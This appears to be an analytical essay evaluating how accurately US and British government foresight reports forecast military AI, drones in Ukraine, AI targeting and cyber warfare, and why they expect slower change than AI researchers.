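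The word "possible" can also hide a high probability. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for a risk that builds up over time. If an event has a probability f each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 1% annual risk of nuclear war therefore becomes a 63.4% risk over a century. Similarly, if the chance that some country first uses fully autonomous weapons were 5% in any year, the chance over the 19 years from 2021 to 2040 would be 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%. An analyst might reasonably call the event a remote prospect for next year, but "possible" would be too weak for the whole period, when the event is likely.

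Vague wording is an old problem in forecasts about intelligent machines. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate long-range forecasts had been. He cites a 1964 prediction that automation would progress by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. By contrast, anyone with the right statistics can check a 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000.

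Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, which made their forecasts harder to judge, since someone who is right half the time deserves more credit for claiming 50% confidence than for claiming 90%. Forecasts usually had no simple baseline for comparison, such as an extension of the existing trend, so it was hard to tell a skilful forecast from an easy one. As far as he could see, the organisers of even the best-known exercises never later checked the results.

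The earliest *Global Trends* report, from 1997, is especially hard to check. In a review carried by Townhall (2012), the intelligence newsletter NightWatch complained that the council had predicted that every nation's "agenda" would change by 2010 but had not explained what an agenda was.

### What earlier reviews found

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, published the best-known critique of *Global Trends* in Foreign Policy in 2012. According to the extract in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), they doubted that anyone could forecast 15 to 20 years ahead much better than chance. They still wanted the council to give explicit, testable probabilities, because small gains in accuracy could be worth a great deal to a government making very expensive decisions. They also urged it to run experiments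 on its methods, even if the chance of finding an improvement was small.

Their scepticism drew on Tetlock's earlier study of 284 experts, who made about 28,000 predictions. According to The Washington Times (2012), when those experts said they were 80% or 90% confident, they were often right only 60% or 70% of the time. A foresight team that relies on expert opinion without checking it could therefore sound too sure.

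Horowitz and Tetlock mostly discussed politics, and some of the early editions' political forecasts clearly failed. In 1997 the council expected a transformation of North Korea to end military tension on the peninsula within 15 years. It also thought the Russian government would struggle to regain its lost authority, two years before Vladimir Putin came to power. It correctly predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, but that is weak evidence of understanding if it did not foresee the cause, the United States invasion in 2003.

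Reviewers have also disagreed about the same passage. The Washington Times called terrorism the worst miss of the 2000 edition because the council had not foreseen an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Defense One's *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* (2014) credited the council with forecasting the spread of terrorism and how terrorist groups would multiply. Both readings are defensible, since the council described a general trend, not an event. Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) found the 2004 edition eerily prescient in some ways and completely wrong in others. Without a list of statements to check and a rule for scoring them, such verdicts depend heavily on which pages the reviewer remembers.

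The National Intelligence Council commissioned an academic review of the first four editions before starting work on *Global Trends 2030*. *Track Record of Global Trends Works* summarizes the findings. The reviewers found that the council had the direction of change right but tended towards "underestimation of the rates of change". Their main example was China, whose power had grown faster than the council expected in each edition. They also thought the word "trends" in the titles suggested more continuity than change, and asked for more attention to crises and sudden breaks.

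The study is useful evidence about pace but not about AI, which hardly appeared in the four editions it covered. *The World of 2030*, a review in the Washington Examiner, noted that the full study was unavailable when *Global Trends 2030* came out. Readers therefore could not check how the academics had reached their conclusion.

No one seems to have published an assessment of the British series' accuracy. In GST 7, the UK Ministry of Defence looked back over 20 years of its reports and described how the world had changed between editions, but it did not assess how accurate its statements had been. Such assessments are rare everywhere. James Wirtz and Roger George, who reviewed the 2008 American edition, observe in *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022) that scholars and intelligence officers have spent little time working out what makes such forecasts succeed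 or fail.

### How well do people forecast military technology?

Forecasts of military technology have a better record than this might suggest, at least in one study from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected predictions for about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including an official army project, a think-tank report and a novel. They reduced these to 81 short statements, including predictions that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous ground targets and that a gun would find a target and fire at it automatically.

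Ten senior army scientists then used public sources to rate how true each statement was, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. Statements about sensors, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. An earlier study by Richard Albright found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computing and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright suggested that computers were easier to forecast because their cost and performance had been improving steadily for years.

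AI is among the technologies that were forecast well, but the foresight reports were not necessarily as accurate. Kott and Perconti excluded statements that were too vague, such as "growing role of information", and would have excluded much of what *Global Trends* says about war. They also removed qualifications, so they treated a statement that a weapon was possible if research went well as a prediction that the weapon would exist.

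Their test also measured capability, not adoption. A statement counted as fully true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a working, tested system, was selling one, or was using one experimentally. This was sensible for a research laboratory, because armies often wait for a war before buying a technology in quantity. But a defence minister also needs to know how many such weapons an enemy will have.

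The most serious limitation, as Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they did not count technologies the forecasters missed. An average of 0.76 across 81 statements equals about 62 correct ones. Suppose 40 other important military technologies appeared by 2020 that none of the five sources mentioned. The forecasters would then have foreseen only 62 of 102, or 61%. They could also have missed all of the most important technologies and still scored 0.76.

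Other researchers have found much lower accuracy. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Much of the difference may come from how the forecasts were scored. Fye's team counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's total length from the predicted year. For a forecast made in 2015 about 2035, that means between 2029 and 2041. If the event happened in 2024, Fye's team would have recorded a failure, while Kott and Perconti would have recorded a success because it happened by 2035. Their method therefore can't show whether forecasters expected change too slowly.

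Expertise helps with only some long-range questions. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time, so this is only weak evidence. Nobody has yet run a similar test on military AI, comparing AI specialists with the generalists who write foresight reports.

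### Scoring one British forecast

GST 7 says AI is "likely" to surpass people on image-based tasks by 2030, a claim precise enough to try scoring. GST 7 does not define "likely", so a scorer has to use the British yardstick's range of about 55–75%, with a midpoint of 65%.

The Brier score then depends on the outcome:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225.
- If it does not, the score is (0.65 − 0)² = 0.4225.

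The ministry would therefore score better than a forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25, if AI surpassed people by the end of 2030, and worse if it did not. The scores also depend on the choice of 0.65. At 0.75, they would be 0.0625 if AI surpassed people by then and 0.5625 if it did not.

A forecaster who uses cautious words cannot earn a very good Brier score, even by using them perfectly. Suppose a team calls 100 events "likely", meaning a 65% chance of each, and 65 of them happen. Its average score is 0.65 × 0.1225 + 0.35 × 0.4225, or about 0.23. Lower scores are better, and this is barely below the 0.25 it would get by giving every event a 50% chance. A team that could correctly give its events a 90% chance would average 0.09. A report full of "likely" might therefore describe uncertainty accurately and still be of little use to planners.

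The larger difficulty is deciding whether the predicted event has happened. In February 2015 Microsoft researchers reported a program that misclassified 4.94% of the photographs in a standard test with 1,000 categories, when allowed five guesses at each, compared with about 5.1% for a trained person. If "image-based tasks" means sorting photographs of this kind, AI had passed people more than nine years before GST 7 came out. The ministry would then score 0.1225 for predicting something that had already happened, when a confident "yes" would have scored almost zero.

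The ministry probably meant something harder, because the same sentence refers to AI's growing ability to put several strands of information into context. In 2024 leading models could describe a complicated photograph but still sometimes miscounted the places where two lines crossed. If the claim covers every visual task that people do well, a single remaining weakness in 2030 would make it false. Scorers using the same wording and looking at the same machines could therefore disagree about whether the claim had come true by 2015 or was still false in 2030.

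For a usable version, a defence ministry might ask whether, by the end of 2030, software will beat the median of 20 trained analysts at identifying vehicles, some of them camouflaged, in 1,000 new drone images. This question is narrower, but its answer would be clear to everyone at the deadline.

### Eight statements compared with events

These eight statements are among the firmest in the American and British reports. Whether each proved accurate is a matter of judgement, and several verdicts would change under a stricter definition.

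| Published | Statement | By | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 (US) | Some states will probably field weapons against sensors and communications | 2025 | Constant jamming in Ukraine; India and Russia have destroyed satellites in tests | Right |
| 2015 (UK) | Armed remote and automated systems "will proliferate" | 2035 | Drones cause most casualties in Ukraine | Right, about ten years early |
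| 2015 (UK) | Technology will "almost certainly" make swarm attacks possible | 2035 | Mass drone raids are common; true swarms are small | Right, early |
| 2015 (UK) | Law and ethics will probably restrict automated systems more than technical limits | 2035 | Jamming and unreliable software have mattered more in Ukraine | Wrong so far |
| 2015 (UK) | Western forces are "likely to insist" that people choose targets | 2035 | Usual practice, but people may have very little time to choose | Open |
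| 2018 (UK) | AI "will probably" come to make decisions automatically | About 2050 | Routine in missile defence, not in command | Open |
| 2021 (US) | Military decisions derived from AI are "likely" to use satellite data in real time | 2040 | American forces were using such systems by 2024 | Right, about 16 years early |
| 2021 (US) | Fully autonomous weapons are "possible" | 2040 | May already have happened in Libya in 2020 | Cannot fail |

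### Drones and autonomy in Ukraine

Ukraine's government said the country produced about two million drones in 2024, and by early 2025 Ukrainian officials attributed about 70% of casualties on both sides to drones. On this evidence, the UK Ministry of Defence was right in 2015 that armed uncrewed systems would proliferate and that cheap machines might give a small force the mass it lacked.

Ukraine had almost no navy left after the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, but it used explosive uncrewed boats, along with missiles, to drive much of the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea. The National Intelligence Council had written in 2021 that lesser powers could achieve "strategic-level effects" with relatively inexpensive automated systems. That statement can't be scored as right or wrong because it described only a possibility, but it was useful for naval planners.

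Most of these drones are remotely piloted rather than autonomous. The pilot watches video from the drone and steers it into the target. As jamming increased, both sides added software that can track a target the pilot has chosen and steer the drone over the last few hundred metres after the radio link fails. Many units avoided radio jamming by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which keeps the pilot in control.

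The popularity of the cable counts against the ministry's 2015 judgement that law and ethics would be the main obstacle. Units would have had much less reason to use kilometres of glass fibre if software had been cheap and reliable enough to find targets by itself. However, Ukraine was fighting for survival, and a European army at peace may well worry more about legal limits than about jamming, so the ministry could still be right about such armies by 2035.

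Whether the 2015 forecast about swarms came true also depends on how the word is defined. If a swarm is any large group of drones, the forecast came true within about ten years. On one night in September 2025 Russia launched more than 800 attack drones and decoys at Ukraine, though most of them followed routes set in advance and did not coordinate. Swarms that do coordinate have reached combat only on a small scale. By that month Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, typically with three drones that set the timing of their strikes among themselves.

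*Global Trends 2040* described the use of autonomous weapons as possible by 2040, but such use may have already occurred when the National Intelligence Council published the report in March 2021. That month, a United Nations panel reported that operators of drones used in Libya the previous year had programmed them to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish whether any drone had chosen a target by itself, so the case remains disputed.

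### AI and the choice of targets

In 2015 the UK Ministry of Defence expected that by 2035 models of social behaviour would help choose targets. Israel appears to have used something very similar in Gaza from late 2023. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, partly based on patterns in their communications and contacts. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

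If the officers' account is accurate, people still chose the targets, as the ministry had predicted Western forces would insist. But 20 seconds is barely enough to read a name and look at a few details, so the forecast can be literally true even when people have little real control. American policy also allows for limited human control, because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, not a person's approval of each shot.

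The National Intelligence Council's forecast about satellite data has the clearest outcome. In February 2024, American forces used computer vision to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The system they used, Maven, combines satellite images with drone video and other data, and NATO bought a version in 2025. The council had called this use of satellite data likely by 2040, and it happened about three years after the forecast.

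The use of AI to choose targets does not show that it chose them well. The council's 2021 warning that machine learning makes mistakes on confusing input is harder to test than the forecasts that armies would use AI, because armies seldom publish their errors.

### Language models and cyber attacks

The general-purpose assistants that the earlier editions had left out arrived in 2022, and armed forces began to adopt them within a few years. In March 2025 the US Defense Department hired Scale AI to build language-model planning tools for its commands in Europe and the Pacific. That December it gave about three million staff access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini.

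These facts are evidence that armies have adopted language models, but not that the models have led to better plans or quicker victories. An officer might use one only to tidy up a memo, which does not change how an army fights. The omission still matters because a headquarters can start using a language model as soon as it opens an account.

The reports were more accurate about cyber warfare. GST 6, published by the UK Ministry of Defence in 2018, said AI could constantly probe an opponent's networks for weaknesses. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The hackers picked the targets and approved a few important steps, while the model did 80% to 90% of the work. It broke into a small number of the organisations, and sometimes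 reported passwords that did not work. The ministry was right about this use of AI, but by writing that it "could" happen, it did not indicate whether it was seven years away or thirty.

The National Intelligence Council forecast more firmly in 2021 that armed forces would increasingly combine cyber attacks with other operations. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukrainian forces relied on. The forecast came true within a year, although the hackers did not need AI.

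### Did the reports expect change too slowly?

The early successes make it look as if the reports consistently underestimated the speed of change, partly because of when they are being scored. In 2026, a forecast for 2035 or 2040 may have come true early or may still be open, but it cannot yet have missed its date. If half of a report's forecasts were too slow and half too fast, a reviewer today would see only the slow ones resolved. The eight statements are also not a random sample.

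A fairer test is a forecast whose date has passed, such as the list consultants made in 2008 of six civilian technologies that could affect American power by 2025. Energy storage was a good choice, because by 2025 batteries were a huge industry, with China far ahead. Clean coal and technologies to slow ageing had done little to change the balance of power. AI appeared only under service robots, and the consultants did not forecast the competition over it between the United States and China. By 2025 the two countries were competing over AI more intensely than over anything on the list, and the United States was restricting exports of advanced chips to keep its lead.

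## Why do these reports expect slower change than many AI researchers do?

The official teams rarely predict when machines will match people, so they disagree with AI researchers mainly about what would happen after that. The teams treat AI as equipment that armed forces have to buy, test and learn to trust, which can take decades. People who expect fast change think that sufficiently capable AI would shorten those steps. The reports also take a long time to produce and the teams consult a narrow range of advisers, which explains part of the difference but probably not most of it.

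### How fast do AI researchers expect change?

AI researchers' forecasts differ by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked published researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

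A more recent panel did not expect faster progress, although it used a different definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts a system as AGI if it outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI does arrive, the median expert forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047.

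Leaders of AI companies expect much faster progress. Many of them believe that more data and computing power will keep improving their models at a predictable rate. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that, if they are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. The official reports therefore differ more sharply from AI companies and people worried about very rapid progress than from AI researchers as a whole.

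Even the experts may underestimate how fast AI is improving. When the 2026 panel began, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Less than three weeks later, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

### A defence paper that starts from fast AI

In December 2024 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published a paper on war between 2035 and 2050. Keith Dear, who runs an AI company and advises the think tank, wrote the paper. *Exploring the Future Operating Environment* (Dear, 2024) starts with forecasts of AI and then considers what they imply for war. The views are Dear's own, not the think tank's.

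Dear took his dates from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Those forecasts had weak AGI, at about the 75th percentile of human ability, arriving in 2027, and a system better than people at every mental task arriving before the end of 2029. ASI, which would also surpass people at physical tasks, would follow in 2032. Dear concluded that the period after 2035 would have "machine-leadership in all decisions", including decisions about war. People would still set a war's aims and limits, but they would rely heavily on the machines' advice, and the fighting would be too fast for them to direct.

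Dear also cited the survey by Grace and colleagues, but he misquoted its date for a 50% chance of machines doing every task better than people as 2040 instead of 2047. He also equated this milestone with weak AGI, although it is much closer to his definition of ASI. The survey's date for something like ASI is 15 years later than Metaculus's, which is still within Dear's period but near its end.

Dear also expects adoption to follow capability very quickly. He argues that taking authority away from a superintelligent machine in wartime would be too risky, and that the law will encourage automation. In his view, leaders will find it hard to justify keeping people in control once bereaved families can prove in court that a machine would probably have kept their relatives safer. The UK Ministry of Defence, by contrast, expected in 2015 that law and ethics would restrain automated systems. Dear's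 legal argument is plausible for lorries and transport aircraft, but less so for combat, where British and American courts have been reluctant to second-guess commanders.

Unlike the official teams, Dear gives probabilities. He gives a 70% chance that AI systems will become better than people at research, invention and construction, and a 95% chance that AI will remain "the servant and not the master". But he gives only a 40% chance that automation will end countries' dependence on people for wealth and military strength by 2050, which is surprisingly low given his confident forecast that machines will lead every decision.

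Dear thinks that if both sides have ASI, wars will still be long and uncertain, and nuclear weapons will still deter. If only one side has it, he thinks that side is almost certain to win.

### What the Council on Foreign Relations asked

On 30 July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal's report on a survey about AI and world power in 2035. CFR collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June, of which 237 covered every section. It recruited people by email from its members and a network of partner institutes. Among those who gave details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older, and 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science.

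The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how widely the ability to build the most advanced AI would have spread by 2035, and how well countries would agree on rules by then. It then asked which events would change their answers, followed by a series of policy questions.

| Question about 2035 | Result |
|---|---|
| Will a few actors or many be able to build the most advanced AI? | 46% leaned towards a few, 54% towards many |
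| Will countries follow common rules on AI? | More than 80% leaned towards fragmented rules |
| Will domestic institutions have kept pace with AI? | Only 5% thought so |
| Which non-state actors will gain most leverage? | Almost 70% chose AI laboratories and large technology firms |
| Does military AI make war between great powers more likely? | Respondents thought so, but CFR gave no percentage |

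CFR's survey told respondents to imagine the most advanced AI of 2035, which "will have advanced considerably", without saying how far. It did not ask them how capable AI would be that year or when it would transform war. One person might have pictured better drone software and another ASI, and both could have answered that military AI makes war more likely. The survey therefore can't show whether foreign-policy experts expect slower progress than AI researchers do. The 5% figure suggests that they expect institutions to fall behind, although that question was about courts and regulators, not armies.

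### Do the reports take too long to produce?

A report that takes three years to produce may describe AI as it was when the work began, and expert opinion can change a great deal in that time. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines surpassing people at every task by 2060. A year later, they gave 2047. A 2024 report that relied on the 2022 survey would have used a date 13 years later than the researchers' newer estimate.

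AI has also become cheaper very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by about 47% every three months, which left it at about 8% of its original level after a year.

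Editions of *Global Trends* came out about four years apart. If the cost fell 13-fold each year, work that cost $29,000 when one edition came out would cost about $1 when the next did (13⁴ ≈ 29,000).

This figure depends heavily on how fast costs fall each year. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research that gives very different rates for two mathematics tests.

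| Basis of the estimate | Fall in one year | Fall if the rate held for four years |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics test | 3.23-fold | About 110-fold |
| A level of performance that AI reached two years earlier | 4.7-fold | About 490-fold |
| Average in Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | About 29,000-fold |
| MATH 500, another mathematics test | 24.5-fold | About 360,000-fold |

These numbers measure the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test. They do not show what new things the best AI can do, or whether it would help to win a battle. Computing is also a small part of the cost of most weapons. If computing accounts for $100 of the cost of a $10,000 drone, making the computing free would save 1%. The drone would still need a motor, explosives and someone to deliver it to the front.

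Cheaper computing can still make new uses affordable. An army that wouldn't analyse all of its drone video at $29 million a day would do so at $1,000 a day. A team working from four-year-old prices might dismiss the idea as unaffordable when a rival had already adopted it.

Institutions can produce reports more quickly. RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), took about six months from start to publication, partly because language models drafted most of the text and researchers checked it. Even so, four companies released major models within 25 days while the team was writing. Sarma and colleagues argue that even annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the world in the late 2020s.

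The best objection to this explanation is that a report on 2055 should not depend on the latest model. A two-year delay matters little over 30 years if the team has estimated the pace of change correctly. Delay can explain why some of the evidence on AI in GST 7 is old, but not why the ministry gave no estimate of how capable AI would be in 2035.

### Does drafting average out the extremes?

Foresight teams gather many opinions and then publish a single text that reviewers from many departments can accept. That process may remove the most dramatic possibilities, and the middle view that remains can mislead. In the CFR survey, only 10% of respondents placed the spread of advanced AI between 40 and 60 on the 100-point scale, because most expected either a few builders or many. A report that predicted a moderate spread would describe an outcome few of them expected.

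Averaging experts' dates can also make change look slower. Suppose five experts expect AI to surpass human generals in 2030, 2032, 2035, 2060 and 2100. The median is 2035, but the mean is 2051 because one very late answer raises it. A planner who saw only the mean would not know that three of the five expected it by 2035.

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to ask what theory of progress each such forecast is based on, rather than average the forecasts. Some forecasters think more computing power will be enough, while others think AI needs new methods. A plan based on the average of their dates may suit neither case.

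But averaging is often a good way to forecast, because combined judgements tend to be more accurate than those of most individuals. Dear relied on Metaculus for this reason. Averaging also removes forecasts of the slowest change along with the fastest, and a team can avoid hiding early dates by averaging probabilities instead of dates. In the example, the chance by 2040 would be 60% if each expert were certain of their date.

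This explanation is plausible, but it has no direct evidence behind it because the official teams have not published the opinions they collected.

### Does breadth make AI one trend among many?

GST 7 covers 22 trends, so it could not focus on only one of them. This breadth becomes a problem when subjects are forecast separately, without accounting for how AI might change the others.

The British ministry treated AI as a response to demographic change, reasoning that shrinking populations would lead some countries to replace soldiers with machines. Dear went further and considered what would follow if machines made population size almost irrelevant to national power. A country with few young people might then have the strongest army.

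Starting from one technology also has risks. Dear's forecasts extend to fusion power, weapons that rebuild themselves in flight, and space industries that might be colonising the solar system by 2035, all of which depend on further breakthroughs. If a scenario needs five independent developments and each has a 70% chance, the chance of all five is about 17% (0.7⁵). A team that included energy and space specialists would probably have questioned some of these claims.

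Covering many topics also doesn't by itself explain why a report expects slow change, since a team can forecast rapid change in one sentence. It better explains why the prospect of ASI hardly affected the other forecasts in FOEs 2040.

### Do the teams ask the wrong people?

The reports' published acknowledgements list many defence, foreign-policy and foresight specialists but no specialist AI laboratories. People from these professions tend to ask who will control a technology and which country will lead. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036*, 47% of respondents expected the United States to lead in technological innovation and 44% expected China to, but these answers do not show whether respondents expected either country to have AGI.

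The make-up of a group can change its conclusions. In the CFR survey, 61% of people aged 35 to 49 and 53% of those aged 50 to 64 expected only a few actors to be able to build the most advanced AI, compared with 32% of those 65 or older. About 57% of respondents under 65 with a recorded age expected this, so CFR would have reported the opposite majority without the oldest group.

However, asking more AI specialists might not produce forecasts that are more accurate or that predict faster change. On the 2026 panel, the superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, covering AI, nuclear war and other dangers. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

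Laboratory staff also have their own interests. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending most on AI often make the boldest predictions about it, so their spending is not independent evidence for those predictions. An official team could still ask laboratory staff what their models can do now and how quickly that has changed, while relying less on the companies' dates for AGI.

### The case for slow adoption

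The official teams may expect slow change because they have thought about how armed forces work. This is the only one of the five explanations that the teams themselves give. In GST 7, the UK Ministry of Defence predicted a gradual move to autonomous systems unless a major war sped it up. Sarma and colleagues note that someone can expect AGI soon and still expect its effects to spread slowly.

Procurement is the most obvious obstacle to rapid change. A navy that has just bought frigates for 30 years of service will not scrap them when better software appears. It can add the software, but the ships' power supply, sensors and weapons will limit what the software can do.

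Armies have good reasons to take time before trusting a new weapon. To be 95% confident that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 uses, an army would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake, because a weapon that erred once in 1,000 uses would have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing them all. If the manufacturer replaces the software every three months, the army may have to repeat many of those trials each time. Rapid progress in AI could therefore delay approval, since the tested version would soon be out of date.

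International law adds another step. Most countries have joined a treaty that requires them to check, before using a new weapon, whether it would be illegal. Lawyers can check a shell fairly easily because it behaves the same way every time, but it is harder to check software that behaves differently in each city and changes with each update.

Enemies also adapt. Dear, who expects very fast progress, accepts what he calls the "Red Queen effect", in which attack and defence both improve quickly and neither gains a lasting advantage. If drones become ten times better at finding tanks, and armies become ten times better at hiding them or shooting down drones, commanders may see little overall change.

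Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more general argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but believe that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly. By that reasoning, an army should be able to automate detecting vehicles in photographs long before it can automate planning a campaign.

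*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention where mistakes can be dangerous. They compare AI with electricity, which factories took about 40 years to exploit fully because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working. Their evidence is civilian, and late adoption can be more dangerous in war, because an army that adopts AI late may be destroyed, while a hospital that does so may treat some patients less well.

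Even if the teams expect armies to adopt AI slowly, they still need to estimate what it will be able to do. An army that needs 15 years to adopt a technology has all the more reason to ask what that technology will be capable of by then.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The argument for faster change begins with AI that does research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that some experts expect AI to improve AI development so much that capabilities explode. There are early signs of such a loop. OpenAI, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, described a model it released in February 2026 as "instrumental in creating itself". Kapoor and colleagues are more doubtful about AI doing open-ended research, because expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests.

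Dear extends the idea to weapons. He imagines sensors at the front sending data to automated laboratories, which design a better drone during the battle. Simulations would test the design and automated factories would build it. Each step that now requires a meeting, a contract or a new production line would take much less time.

Suppose a new weapon takes 15 years: three to agree on requirements and funding, five to design it, three to test it and four to produce it in quantity. If AI makes design and testing ten times faster, those eight years shrink to 0.8, and the total falls to 7.8 years. Even instant design and testing would leave seven years. To go much lower, AI would have to speed up factories and government decisions as well.

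Physical work is likely to be harder to speed up. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that physical research and development will probably have advanced proportionally less than digital work by 2030, but that people will then have stronger incentives to remove the remaining delays and AI may help them. Software can also avoid many of the delays, as the Pentagon's quick adoption of commercial language models shows.

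The two sides disagree about whether the time that people and organisations need will stay roughly the same as AI improves. Kapoor and colleagues think this time will remain the main limit, although reform can shorten it. They describe the opposing view as a belief that superintelligence would remove such obstacles. In the example, Kapoor and colleagues would focus on the seven years that remain after AI has finished the design, while Dear would expect AI to shorten those years too. The two sides could agree on the date of AGI and still disagree by decades about when it would transform an army.

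Ukraine adopted drones rapidly under the pressure of invasion, and people rather than AI did most of the work, so its experience does not settle whether AI will speed up military change. An army at peace that used AI to design, test and approve a new weapon, and fielded it within months, would be better evidence.
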